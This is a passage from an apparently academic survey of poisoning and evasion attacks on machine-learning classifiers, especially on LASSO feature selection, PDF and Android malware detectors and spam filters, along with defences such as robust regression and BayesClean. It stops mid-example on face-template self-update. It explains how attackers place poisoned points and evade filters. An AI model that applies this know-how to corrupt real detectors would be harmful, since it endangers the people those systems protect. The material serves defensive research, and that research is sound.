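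### Features that can't change gradually

Keyword counts are whole numbers, so an attacker can't raise one by 0.3. In such cases, Xiao and colleagues take the features with the largest gradients, change them one at a time in the direction the gradient indicates, and calculate W for each resulting point. They then move to the best of these points and repeat.

Categorical features are harder to optimise with gradients. A learning system usually represents a house's neighbourhood with one column per neighbourhood, with a 1 in the column for the correct neighbourhood and a 0 in the rest. A gradient step might produce 0.4 in one column and 0.6 in another, which doesn't correspond to any real house. Earlier attacks on regression either rounded such values afterwards or left the categories unchanged.

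Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, include the choice of category in the two-level problem. They reduce the two levels to one by replacing the inner problem with its optimality conditions, then pass the result to a commercial solver. The solver found the best attack only for toy problems with a single planted point and at most two features of each type.

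For realistic sizes, they alternate between two steps. First, they improve the numerical features of the planted points in small batches, holding all other points fixed. Then, for each planted point, they consider switching every categorical feature either to the option with the highest weight, which pushes the prediction up, or to the option with the lowest. They choose whichever moves the prediction further from the point's label, keep the change if it increases the overall damage, and refit.

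On a set of house prices with 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, the attacks by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues raised the model's error on its clean training data 5% to 9% above its level under the best earlier attack, which left the categories fixed. On healthcare data the increase was 1% to 4%. On the house prices it was 22% to 36% when the researchers set the ridge penalty to 0.1 instead of choosing it by cross-validation. So a designer who tests only attacks on numerical features will underestimate the damage, by an amount that depends on the data and the penalty. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how close their attacks are to the best possible one.

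### Limits on how bad the best attack could be

A designer needs an upper bound on the damage from any permitted attack to know how much worse the best attack could be than one found by local search. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, calculate such bounds for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The attacker adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and chooses their features to maximise the model's loss on the clean training data. Unlike W, this objective leaves out the penalty.

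They too replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions, then rewrite these so that the only difficult parts left are products of two unknowns, such as a weight and a value derived from a planted point's features. Given the range of each unknown, a solver can replace the product with simpler, slightly looser constraints. The best attack under these constraints is at least as damaging as any real one, so its loss is an upper limit on the loss a real attack can cause. The solver then divides the ranges into smaller pieces to lower this limit.

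Local search alone did serious harm. Moreira Costa and colleagues ran it from five random starting points on each of eight data sets. On a set of spam and legitimate emails, planting 69 points among 1,380 training emails reduced accuracy on test emails by an average of 26 percentage points. Planting four times as many points hardly reduced accuracy further, although the loss kept rising. The loss and the number of errors can therefore diverge in real data, as they did in the PDF example.

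In one of the runs with 69 planted points, the best attack produced a loss of 913. A model that gave every email a 50% chance of being spam would have a loss of 957, so the poisoned model was almost as uninformative as a coin toss. The upper limit was 967, so no attack with the same number of points could raise the loss by more than another 6%, apart from small numerical approximations in the calculation. For a data set on breast cancer diagnosis, planting points equal in number to 5% of the clean ones gave a loss of 46, with an upper limit of 74. The worst attack on that data set could therefore be up to 62% more damaging than the best one found.

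Moreira Costa and colleagues tried four versions of the method on 32 combinations of data set and number of planted points. In all 128 runs, the solver failed to prove within an hour that it had found the best attack. Their attacker can also choose feature values that no real item could have, such as a fraction where the data contain only whole numbers. A real attacker has fewer options, so the upper limits on damage still apply to her, but she may do much less damage than these attacks suggest.

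Both papers hold the penalty strength λ fixed during the attack, but an operator might choose it again on the poisoned data. Moreira Costa and colleagues report that Carnerero-Cano and others modelled this in 2021 for logistic regression. The chosen penalty increased with the number of planted points, which pulled all the model's weights towards zero.

Both papers rely on the ridge penalty, which has no corners and gives the learner a single best set of weights, and neither deals with LASSO. Moreira Costa and colleagues think their approach could extend to other models that minimise a convex loss with a penalty, but they haven't tried it on one that sets weights to exactly zero. For LASSO, a designer can measure the damage from the attacks that a local search finds, but these papers give no upper limit on the damage a better attack could do.

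## How strongly poisoning affects feature selection, and how much the attacker must know

In 2015, Xiao and colleagues tested their attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. They measured how much harm a given number of planted points does, and whether an attacker needs the real training data to cause it.

### The PDF experiment

The researchers collected 5,993 malicious files from Contagio, a malware archive, and 5,951 harmless files from the web. They took 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files in chronological order. Each feature was the count of one keyword, capped at 20 and divided by 20 to give a value between 0 and 1. They drew five pairs of training and test sets from the remaining files, with 300 files for training and 5,000 for testing in each pair, and averaged the results.

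The attacker planted up to 75 points, or 20% of the enlarged training set. To see how much her careful placement mattered, the researchers also tried a crude attack that copied random training files and swapped their labels.

Without poisoning, LASSO misclassified about 2% of the 5,000 test files. With 75 planted points, it misclassified about 20%. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. Random copies with swapped labels did much less damage, so most of the harm came from where the attacker placed her points.

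### Measuring how much a selection has changed

The error rate doesn't show whether the detector still relies on the same keywords. To find out, Xiao and colleagues used an index that Ludmila Kuncheva had proposed in 2007 to measure how much a selection varies when the training data vary at random. It compares two subsets of equal size:

index = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Here d is the total number of features, k is the number in each subset, and r is the number the subsets share. The researchers ranked the keywords by absolute weight and compared the top 30 with and without poisoning.

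Two subsets of 30 keywords drawn at random from 114 share 30 × 30 ÷ 114 = 7.9 keywords on average. The index subtracts this chance overlap and rescales the result so that identical subsets score 1:

| Keywords in common, out of 30 | Index |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| 8 | About 0 |
| 0 | −0.36 |

The correction for chance matters more for larger subsets. The researchers also compared the top 50 keywords, and two random subsets of that size share 22 on average. The index is 0 for this 44% overlap because chance alone would produce it, although the percentage by itself could suggest a partly stable selection.

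LASSO's index fell to nearly zero before the poisoned fraction reached 5%, or about 15 points added to 300 files. The elastic net's index also fell quickly, while ridge regression was more robust.

Poisoning affected LASSO's accuracy less than its feature selection. Although 5% poisoning had been enough to disrupt the selection, LASSO still classified about 80% of the test files correctly at 20% poisoning. Many PDF keywords probably carry similar information, so a detector that loses most of its original keywords can still find useful ones among the replacements.

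The index may also exaggerate the change for LASSO. If LASSO gives fewer than 30 keywords a nonzero weight, the remaining places in the ranking go to keywords with zero weight, whose order the weights don't determine. Two selections could then differ in keywords that the detector ignores.

### Whether the attacker controls the selection

Xiao and colleagues conclude that attackers who plant a small fraction of the training data can "completely control" which features these methods select. Their results support the weaker claim in their abstract, that the attack makes LASSO's choice of features almost random.

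An index near zero shows only that the poisoned and clean selections overlap about as much as they would by chance. An attacker who forced the detector to use 30 keywords of her choice would get this result if 8 of them happened to be in the clean selection, and so would an attacker who had no idea which keywords would be selected. To demonstrate control over the selection, the researchers would have had to name a target subset in advance and compare the poisoned selection with it. Their attacker had no target subset, since her objective was to raise the learner's loss.

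The difference matters to an attacker who plans to evade the detector later. A truly random selection of 30 keywords would leave out any given keyword 74% of the time, which is useful if she wants the keyword for scripts excluded. But if three related keywords each reveal her files, a random selection would leave out all three only 40% of the time. And if she wants the detector to rely on a particular keyword that she can easily change, a random selection would include it 26% of the time.

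In 2020, Li and colleagues directly tested whether an attacker could choose which features to promote and which to suppress. Besides the gasoline experiment, they used artificial data with 30 samples and 50 features. By changing only the values that LASSO was trained to predict, the attacker suppressed one chosen feature and promoted another, while the other weights stayed almost the same.

They also attacked two variants of LASSO that select features in groups. One experiment simulated 30 sensors locating four signal sources among 50 possible directions, a task with military uses. The attack hid one source and created a false one. The other experiment predicted temperatures in Brazil from climate records at 403 places in the ocean. The attacker suppressed the most informative place, just off the Brazilian coast, and promoted another chosen beforehand. This reduced the share of temperature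 variation that the model explained on later data from 55% to 37%.

This is much closer to control than anything in the PDF experiment, but the attacker here is also more powerful, because she can alter existing records. Her changes can also be large. In the sensor experiment, she could change each measurement by up to 1.5, when the standard deviation of the ordinary noise was only 0.1. Li and colleagues write that the altered signals look like normal noise and that the attack is hard to detect, but they did not test this with a detector. An operator who knew the usual noise level might well notice changes close to 1.5.

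### Why LASSO suffered most

Xiao and colleagues explain LASSO's poor showing, despite its reputation for robustness, in terms of bias and variance. Variance is the part of a model's error that comes from the particular training sample, and bias is the part that would remain on average over many samples. LASSO uses few features, which lowers the variance but raises the bias somewhat. This helps against random errors in the data, which tend to cancel out. A poisoner, however, places all her points to push the model in the same direction, which adds to LASSO's already higher bias.

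They also suggest that ridge regression did better because it uses more features and spreads its weight more evenly among them, so each training point has less influence on the selection. Spreading the weight also made the second spam filter in the earlier example harder to evade. Xiao and colleagues point out that Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found in 2014 that LASSO's penalty can also make evasion easier.

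Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them. The researchers did not measure bias and variance under attack, and they list this as future work. The three methods ended with similar error rates, so ridge regression's advantage was clearer in the stability of its feature selection than in the number of files it classified correctly.

### Small training sets and convenient labels

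A training set of 300 files for 114 keywords has fewer than three files per keyword. With so little data, the selected features vary considerably even without an attacker, and a few planted points have a large effect. A real detector might learn from hundreds of thousands of files, and the researchers did not establish how the damage depends on the ratio of files to features.

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* restates a 2013 proof by Abhradeep Thakurta and Adam Smith that LASSO can withstand a limited number of planted points of bounded size, even from an attacker who sees all the data. For normally distributed features, the number of training rows needed grows with the square of the number of planted points and the fourth power of the number of relevant features.

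The guarantee therefore covers a smaller fraction of the data as the training set grows. With 100 times as many rows, it covers only 10 times as many planted points, which is a tenth of the original fraction. A larger training set protects against an attacker who can plant only 15 files, but the guarantee eventually stops applying if the attacker always supplies 5% of the collection. It also assumes well-behaved data, and keyword counts in PDF files probably don't meet that assumption.

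The PDF experiment was also limited in that it covered a single task and took the labels of the planted points as given. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can do once she has a way to get the labels she needs.

### Attacking without the real training data

To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, Xiao and colleagues drew five more sets of 300 files from the same collection. The attacker designed her points on one of these surrogate sets, and the researchers then added the points to the real training set. These attacks affected the error and the feature selection about as much as attacks designed on the real data, so keeping the training files secret would have given this detector almost no protection.

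A likely reason is that the three methods minimise squared error, so the training data affect the weights only through the average of each feature, the average label, and the average products of features with each other and with the label. Two random samples from one collection have roughly similar averages, so a point that does harm in one usually does harm in the other.

The attacker's goal also made her task easier. She wanted to raise the error any way she could, so she didn't need to predict exactly which keywords the real detector would select. Her surrogate data were also nearly ideal, since they came from the same source as the real data and in the same quantity. The experiment doesn't show how well she would have done with files from elsewhere, which could have misled her as the pharmacists' mailing list misled the spammer in the earlier example.

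### When seeing the data makes the difference

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* appears to contradict this finding. The paper compares two attackers of LASSO who both know the selection algorithm and the exact probability distribution of the data. The data-aware attacker sees the training set before choosing her poisoning points, while the data-oblivious attacker must choose them before the training set is drawn. Either attacker succeeds if the selected features change at all.

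The theorem holds for any number of planted points and any two probabilities. For 1% and 99%, for example, there is a feature selection problem in which no data-oblivious attacker wins more than 1% of the time, but some data-aware attacker who plants the same number of points wins at least 99% of the time.

The proof rests on what the paper calls unstable features. These are irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the label in one particular training set, strongly enough that a few planted points would get them selected. Suppose that each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unstable and that there are 50,000 of them. The chance that at least one is unstable is then

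1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 = 99.3%

A data-aware attacker searches the training set for the unstable feature and uses all her planted rows to promote it. A data-oblivious attacker knows that an unstable feature almost certainly exists but not which one it is, because in the constructed problem all the irrelevant features look alike in advance. If she picks one, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. She can't promote them all either, because the rules limit the total size of each planted row, and dividing that total among 50,000 features leaves almost nothing for each.

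Experiments in the same paper show how the advantage grows with knowledge of the training data. The attackers saw between 0% and 100% of the training rows, picked the feature that looked most unstable in those rows, and planted rows with a 1 for that feature and a 0 for every other. Their attacks therefore differed only in the chosen feature. On artificial data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, an attacker who had seen none of the training rows needed many more planted rows than one who had seen them all.

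The researchers found similar results in two sets of medical data, one with 5,748 genes for 171 patients and the other with 19,993 genes for 187 smokers. Even an attacker who had seen half the patients could not identify the most unstable gene. Partial knowledge was more useful on images of handwritten digits, where each pixel is a feature. The researchers attribute this to the digit data being less noisy than the gene data.

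### Why the two results are compatible

The attacker with surrogate PDF files counts as data-oblivious, and she knows less than the attacker in the theorem because she has only a sample from the distribution. But the theorem establishes only that secrecy helps a great deal in some problems, and the PDF detector differs from the constructed problem in several ways.

One difference is the number of features. The detector had 114 keywords and 300 files, whereas the artificial data had more than a thousand features for every row. With so many irrelevant features, a few are almost certain to look relevant by chance. Which ones do so varies from one sample to the next, so an attacker can't identify them from surrogate data.

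The attacks also differ in size. The PDF attacker could plant up to 75 points and set every keyword in each one to any permitted count, so a single point could affect many keywords at once. The theorem rules out such broad changes by limiting the size of each row.

Surrogate data are enough for general disruption but much less useful for flipping one borderline feature with as few points as possible. Suppose LASSO selects any keyword whose correlation with the label exceeds 0.3. With 300 files, sampling error shifts a weak correlation by less than 0.06 about two thirds of the time. If a keyword's correlation is 0.8 in the attacker's surrogate data, she can be confident that the real detector relies on it and can design points that weaken that correlation. If two other keywords have correlations of 0.25 and 0.28, she can't tell which of them is closer to the threshold in the real data.

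For classification, the same paper constructs a problem and proves that a data-aware attacker can raise the error in proportion to the poisoned fraction, while a data-oblivious attacker can raise it only in proportion to the square of that fraction. But the data-oblivious attacker in this problem doesn't know the rule that separates the two classes. Surrogate data would show her roughly where the boundary lies, which would probably remove much of the gap between the two attackers.

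### What else an attacker may not know

Training data are only part of what a designer can keep secret. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, propose a model that describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- **Features**: which features she knows
- **Algorithm**: how much she knows about the learning algorithm
- **Instances**: which labelled training samples she has
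- **Leverage**: which features she can change

The initials spell FAIL. The model overlaps with the attacker model of Biggio and colleagues, but its purpose is to have researchers weaken the attacker along one dimension at a time and measure the effect. Applied to the studies of feature selection, it shows what they have in common:

| | PDF attacker with surrogate data | Data-oblivious attacker | Attacker who alters records |
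|---|---|---|---|
| Features | All | All | All |
| Algorithm | Known | Known | Known |
| Instances | None, but 300 similar files | None, but the exact distribution | All |
| Leverage | Any keyword in the files she adds | Any feature, with a limit on the size of each row | Any value, with a limit on the total change |

All three attackers know every feature and the algorithm, so the finding that surrogate data work as well as real data applies to secret training samples but not to secret features. Suciu and colleagues note that security companies often rely on secret features. A malware detector, for example, may combine well-known features, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score.

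They tested the dimensions with a poisoning attack called StingRay. Its attacker faces the labelling problem that the PDF experiment set aside, though the attack doesn't target feature selection. In one test, the attacker has a malicious Android app and wants Drebin, the malware detector described earlier, to classify it as harmless. She takes harmless apps that resemble hers and adds ten of her app's features, such as permissions, to each. If antivirus software still labels the altered apps as harmless, training on them makes Drebin treat those features as less suspicious.

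To check the labels, the researchers built 19,632 such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. In 7,785 cases, the original app no longer counted as harmless, probably because antivirus products had learned to detect it since Drebin's designers collected their data. Of the other 11,847 altered apps, 89% kept the harmless label. An attacker who checks that her original apps still count as harmless can therefore usually get the labels she needs without controlling whoever assigns them.

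When the attacker had full knowledge, StingRay got the malicious app accepted in 50% of attempts, using 77 planted apps on average and hardly affecting Drebin's overall performance. When she knew only 20% or 60% of the features, her success rate was at most 12%. She trained her own copy of the detector on the features she knew, but attacks that worked on this copy often failed on Drebin.

StingRay was also less effective against Drebin when the attacker's leverage was limited to features from an app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components. These make up about 40% of Drebin's features. The effect was larger for a system that uses blacklists of misbehaving computers, among other data, to predict which organisations will suffer a data breach. An attacker who could influence only a limited number of its features succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 63% for one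 with wider influence.

Knowing the training data mattered more for StingRay than for the attack on PDF files. The planted apps worked best when Drebin's training set also contained the harmless apps they were based on, which an attacker with only similar apps could not count on. StingRay has to get one particular app accepted without disturbing much else, so it depends more on the details of the training set than an attack meant to do any damage it can.

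How much each dimension matters also depends on the system. Suciu and colleagues ran StingRay against a neural network that classifies photographs. It succeeded in 70% of attempts, with 16 planted images on average. Hiding the network's architecture gave little protection, because the attacker could use a similar one. She succeeded more often when the researchers prevented her from altering part of each image.

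That last result is possible only because StingRay follows a fixed procedure, which doesn't always find the best attack. A designer who uses such a procedure should therefore simulate weaker attackers as well as the most powerful one.

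## Making feature selection harder to attack

An attacker can exploit feature selection by evading a detector whose selected features are easy to change, or by poisoning the training data so that the selection method picks poor features. Protecting against one attack doesn't necessarily protect against the other. Removing planted files from the training data doesn't stop an attacker who only edits her own malicious file after training. A selection method that favours features that make evasion hard still has to identify those features from data that an attacker may have poisoned.

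### Why fewer features can mean fewer changes

Suppose ten words are typical of one kind of spam and usually occur together. A filter gives each a weight of 0.5 and adds a constant of −2.0, so an email with all ten scores 3.0. The spammer has to disguise seven words to get the score below 0. Because the words are largely redundant, a designer could select only two of them, give each a weight of 2.5 and catch almost the same spam. The email still scores 3.0, but the spammer only has to disguise two words.

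Ordinary feature selection discards redundant features because they add little accuracy. They are useful against an attacker, though, because she has to change them as well. In the spam experiment described earlier, the model that best withstood evasion had the largest vocabulary. But a few features that the attacker can't change may protect a system better than hundreds that she can.

### Adding resistance to evasion to the selection criterion

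Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, therefore select features for both accuracy and resistance to evasion. They look for the set F, of a given size, that maximises

G(F) + τS(F)

G is the classifier's accuracy without an attack. S is the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious sample past the classifier, averaged over all malicious samples. The designer sets τ (tau), the weight given to resistance to attack.

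To calculate S, the designer has to simulate the best evasion for every malicious sample. For nonlinear classifiers, Zhang and colleagues follow the gradient from two starting points, the malicious sample and the nearest legitimate one, and keep the result that needs the smaller change.

There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 words out of 500, so nobody can try them all. Zhang and colleagues use a wrapper search, which trains the actual classifier on one candidate set after another. In its forward version, the search starts with no features and repeats these steps:

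1. Add each unselected feature in turn to the current set, and estimate G and S for the result by cross-validation.
2. Divide τ by the largest S among these candidates, which keeps the two terms on a similar scale.
3. Keep the feature that gives the highest total.

The backward version starts with all the features and removes them one at a time.

Suppose τ is 0.5. Adding "invoice" would give an accuracy of 97% and an S of 4.0, while adding "refund" would give 96.5% and 4.2. The totals are 0.97 + 0.5 × 4.0/4.2 = 1.446 for "invoice" and 0.965 + 0.5 = 1.465 for "refund". This search therefore selects "refund", although an ordinary search would select "invoice".

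The search takes a lot of computing. Choosing 100 words out of 500 means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets, which takes 225,250 rounds of training with five-fold cross-validation. An ordinary wrapper search needs these rounds too, but here the designer also has to attack every classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may not matter much, because designers often select features before deployment, but it matters more to an operator who repeats the selection every month.

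They tested the forward search on the TREC 2007 emails with a linear SVM, after using information gain to cut the vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500. In each of five runs, they trained on 2,500 emails and tested on another 2,500. They measured the share of spam the filter caught at a threshold that blocked 1% of legitimate email, and chose τ so that, without an attack, this share would fall by no more than 1%.

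The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words and had either perfect knowledge or a surrogate classifier trained on 500 emails. In both cases, the adversary-aware filter caught significantly more spam under attack than the ordinary one with 100, 200, 300 or 400 selected words. Without an attack, the difference was not statistically significant. However, Zhang and colleagues note that a spammer who knows which words the filter uses may still get past it almost every time by changing up to 20 words, even with only a surrogate classifier.

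The results for malicious PDF files were less clear. Zhang and colleagues used the backward search and a nonlinear SVM, with 500 training files in each of ten runs. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but not remove any, because removing an object can break the file. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, few of the improvements were statistically significant. Against an attacker with a surrogate classifier, the improvement was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords when the attacker could add more than three keywords to a file. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small training sets and the nonlinear classifier made the results vary so much.

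The PDF search mostly kept keywords that were more frequent in malicious files than in harmless ones. An attacker who can only add keywords can't remove these. This suggests a method that needs much less computation because it skips the simulated attacks and prefers features with low values in harmless files. Zhang and colleagues propose this method but leave it for future work.

Earlier researchers had used another shortcut, taking evenly spread weights as a sign that a linear filter would be hard to evade. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between evenness and S. They suspect this is because evenness takes no account of the data. For example, a filter can spread its weight over hundreds of words and still be easy to evade if a typical spam email contains only two of them.

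A designer can also keep the features and change how the classifier learns from them. Demontis and colleagues did this for Drebin, the Android malware detector, and report that their method reduces the effect of evasion but slightly lowers the detection rate when there is no attack.

### Attackers who substitute one feature for another

Counting changed words can overestimate how hard evasion is, because some changes barely hinder the attacker. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studies attackers who replace a feature with an equivalent one. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or "claerance" instead of "clearance", and readers will still understand the message. Someone writing a malicious script can copy a file with either of two Unix commands.

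Feature selection makes such substitutions more effective. If the filter uses both "money" and "cash", a spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" only exchanges one suspicious word for another. But if feature selection has dropped "cash" because it added little accuracy, the same substitution removes a suspicious word and replaces it with one the filter ignores.

Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on Enron emails with between 5 and 1,000 features, then simulated spammers who could send only a limited number of test emails and would alter their message only to a limited extent. Reaching the lowest error tended to take more features with these spammers than without them, so a designer who chooses the number of features by ordinary cross-validation will tend to choose too few. When much of the email was malicious, evasion could cause most of the errors, and substitution could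 make this worse.

Their simpler remedy is to group equivalent words and give the classifier one feature per group, which is 1 if the email contains any word in the group. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the feature unchanged. But the designer has to anticipate the substitutes, and a spammer who writes "dough" may get around the grouping. Broad groups also discard information. For example, a group of all words that differ from "cash" by at most two letters would include "wish".

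Their other remedy treats the problem as a game in which the designer chooses the weights first and every attacker then responds with her best evasion. The designer minimises the errors that remain after these responses, plus LASSO's penalty on the weights, so the method selects features and anticipates evasion at the same time. The full calculation is too large to solve, so Li and Vorobeychik group the attackers into 100 clusters and add possible evasions to the calculation as they find them. They report that this method significantly outperformed earlier ones.

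### Four responses to poisoning

These methods all trust the training data. Suppose a PDF detector uses Zhang and colleagues' method and so favours keywords that are common in malicious files and rare in harmless ones. An attacker could plant harmless files full of those keywords, and the search would no longer see any reason to select them. Designers have four main ways to protect the selection itself:

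| Response | Assumption | Cost when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out suspicious training points | Planted points look different from genuine ones | Loses unusual but genuine points |
| Use robust regression, which limits or discards large errors | Planted points fit the model worse than genuine ones | Loses information from genuine points that fit badly |
| Use a stronger or less sparse penalty | The designer can choose its strength without being misled by planted points | Ignores real patterns if the penalty is too strong, or keeps more features to measure |
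| Control who supplies data and labels | The approved suppliers are honest and nobody has compromised them | Leaves less data, perhaps with fewer new kinds of malware |

Filtering can work perfectly when its assumption about the attacker's planted points is correct. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, designed four filters against a single attack, whose planted points lie unusually close together. One of the filters flags any point whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is small. On two sets of images, this filter and one other flagged every planted point and no genuine ones. Many general-purpose filters would tend to miss this attack because they look for isolated points. A filter that looks for crowded points, however, would miss an attack whose planted points are spread out.

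Robust regression depends on the errors instead. The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose a designer has seven genuine readings of 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, which average 20, and an attacker adds three readings of 40. The average rises to 26. If the designer discards the three readings furthest from 26, which are the planted ones, the average returns to 20.

If the attacker adds three readings of 26 instead, the average rises only to 21.8. The three readings furthest from it are now 14 and 16, which are genuine, and one of the 26s. Discarding them raises the average to 23.1. On the next round the designer discards 14, 16 and 18, and the average settles at 24.3, which is a worse estimate than the 21.8 the designer would have had without the defence.

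Limiting how much data each supplier can contribute avoids the need to recognise bad points. For example, an email provider could count only one report per account each month, so the spammer who planted 100 emails would need 100 accounts. Such limits are less useful when many suppliers share a weakness. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that industrial sensors often come from a few manufacturers, so an attacker who can compromise one sensor can often compromise many more with little extra effort. Checking labels isn't enough either, because the Android apps that Suciu and colleagues planted usually kept the harmless label that antivirus software gave them.

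### Choosing the penalty while the data are being poisoned

A stronger penalty would have made the two-feature PDF detector from the section on poisoning harder to attack. With a penalty strength λ of 0.3, three planted files were enough to make LASSO select the second feature. With a λ of 0.35, the attacker would have needed five, but LASSO would also have left out a useful feature whose correlation with the label was 0.33.

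Xiao and colleagues showed in 2015 how badly poisoning could disrupt feature selection, but they kept λ fixed however many points the attacker planted. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that fixing λ made the methods look weaker than they are, because a designer could choose it again as the data change. In their version, the designer trains on the poisoned data and chooses the λ that gives the lowest loss on a small set of trusted data. The attacker knows this and places her points to make that loss as high as possible.

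Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression and neural networks on three tasks, such as telling pictures of trousers from pictures of pullovers. The designer had 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones, and the attacker could replace up to 35% of the training images. When the penalty's strength, λ, was fixed too high, accuracy suffered even without an attack, and when it was fixed too low, the model was easy to poison. Choosing λ on trusted data reduced the damage and, as in their 2021 study of logistic regression, the chosen value rose with the number of planted points. The penalty also made feature selection more stable under poisoning.

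Their criticism of the fixed λ is fair, but they used different classifiers and tested them on images instead of PDF files, so it remains unclear how much better the 2015 detector would have done. The defence also relies on the trusted data, because choosing λ on data that the attacker has poisoned could favour a value that suits the points she added. A designer with 500 trusted items should also check how well a model trained on those alone performs.

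A stronger penalty can also interfere with other defences. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention earlier work on SVMs suggesting that a stronger penalty sometimes makes filters for unusual points less effective. With LASSO, a stronger penalty also typically removes more features, which may make the detector easier to evade.

### Stealthy poisoning in regression

Most earlier tests of defences for regression used attackers who tried only to do as much damage as possible. In the 2026 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues simulated attackers who also tried, to varying degrees, to avoid detection. The attackers knew the training data and the model but not which defence the designer used. The researchers poisoned up to 45% of the data in four datasets, which covered loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances.

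They tested five existing defences:

- **TRIM** repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors.
- **Huber regression** limits the influence of large errors.
- **SEVER** discards points that pull the model in an unusual way.
- **Proda** fits models to many small groups of points, refits each to the points it predicts best and keeps the most accurate.
- **DUTI** uses a small trusted set to find the training points that cause the most errors.

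When the attacker put stealth first, most of the defences in the initial comparison (TRIM, Huber and SEVER) gave a larger error than no defence. Even when she ignored stealth, some defences helped only while she controlled less than about 15% of the data. However, the more she tried to hide her attacks, the less damage they did to an undefended model.

The researchers' settings for the defences may explain part of this failure. The user of TRIM, SEVER or Proda must choose in advance how many points to discard, and the researchers chose 40% throughout. If an attacker has planted 5% of the data, discarding 40% removes more than a third of the genuine points. A real designer wouldn't know the right number either, but might choose a smaller one.

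Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that needs neither this number nor a trusted set. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty, and rejects points that are too many standard deviations from the prediction. Planted points that don't fit the genuine ones increase the uncertainty, so the accepted range widens as poisoning increases. The printed formula may contain a misprint. It compares absolute values and would accept a point far below a positive prediction, which doesn't match the description.

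BayesClean did better than most other defences once the attacker controlled more than 20% to 30% of the data, even when the attacker tried to hide. With less poisoning, it did about as well as they did. DUTI also did well, except on house prices, but it had the advantage of trusted data. Neural networks were harder to defend, and the defences sometimes increased their error.

BayesClean may discard a lot of good data. In the experiments, it kept only points within half a standard deviation of the prediction. If the prediction errors on genuine points follow a normal distribution, it would keep about 38% of those points, or 97 of the 253 houses in the training data on house prices. A simple model may still work with so few points, but a rare kind of house could disappear from the data.

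The study measured prediction errors, not which features a model selects. It also used no penalty on the weights, because cross-validation on clean data had chosen one so weak that it made hardly any difference. The study therefore doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped against stealthy attacks. But LASSO learns from whatever points a filter lets through, so a filter that misses stealthy points can't protect LASSO's feature selection from them.

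### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The 2026 attackers beat several defences without knowing about them, so the same experiments can't show how BayesClean would fare against an attacker who knows its rule. Under security by design, the designer should assume that the attacker knows it. The designer then adds the defence to the attacker's knowledge in the attacker model and searches for the most damaging points that the defence would still accept.

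For a simple rule, a designer can work out the result exactly. Take the seven genuine readings again, and suppose that a trusted source puts the true average at 20. The designer accepts only readings within a certain distance of 20. An attacker who knows the limit plants three readings right at the upper end:

| Greatest accepted distance from 20 | Genuine readings kept | Average after the attack |
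|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 21.0 |

An attacker who didn't know the rule might plant readings of 40, and all three limits would look perfect. Tightening the limit from 7 to 5 hardly helps against an attacker who does know the rule. Her readings are less extreme, but the rule also discards two genuine ones, so hers make up three of the eight left instead of three of ten.

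## The same reasoning applied to face templates and clustering

Besides feature selection, the Cagliari group used the same attacker model on two other components that learn from data outsiders can supply: the stored templates of face verification systems, and clustering software that sorts new malware into groups. In both cases the system learns without anyone checking labels.

### A template that updates itself

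A face verification system compares a new picture of a user with a template stored when she enrolled. Faces look different with age, beards and lighting, so some systems update the template using the pictures they accept in daily use. Researchers call this template self-update.

Roli and colleagues describe a simple version. Software reduces each picture to a short list of numbers using principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the main ways in which a set of images differ. The template is the average of five such lists. The system accepts a user if her picture is similar enough to the template. If the similarity also exceeds a stricter update threshold, the new picture's list replaces the oldest one in the average.

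The attacker wants to log in as a particular victim using her own face, after submitting as few fake faces as possible. She can hold printed faces up to the camera while claiming to be the victim. With perfect knowledge, she knows the victim's template, the algorithms and both thresholds. With limited knowledge, she doesn't know the template but has a photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network, that is similar enough to trigger an update.

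The strict threshold stops her from submitting her own face straight away. But the system measures similarity to the current template, which moves with every update. She can submit a picture that only just passes and lies in the direction of her own face, wait for the template to move, and repeat.

In a constructed example, a single number describes each face. The victim's face is at 0 and the attacker's is at 5. The system accepts any picture within 3 of the template and updates the template with any picture within 2. All five stored pictures are at 0.

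| Pictures submitted | Latest picture | Template | Attacker's own face | Victim's face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.40 | Rejected | Accepted |
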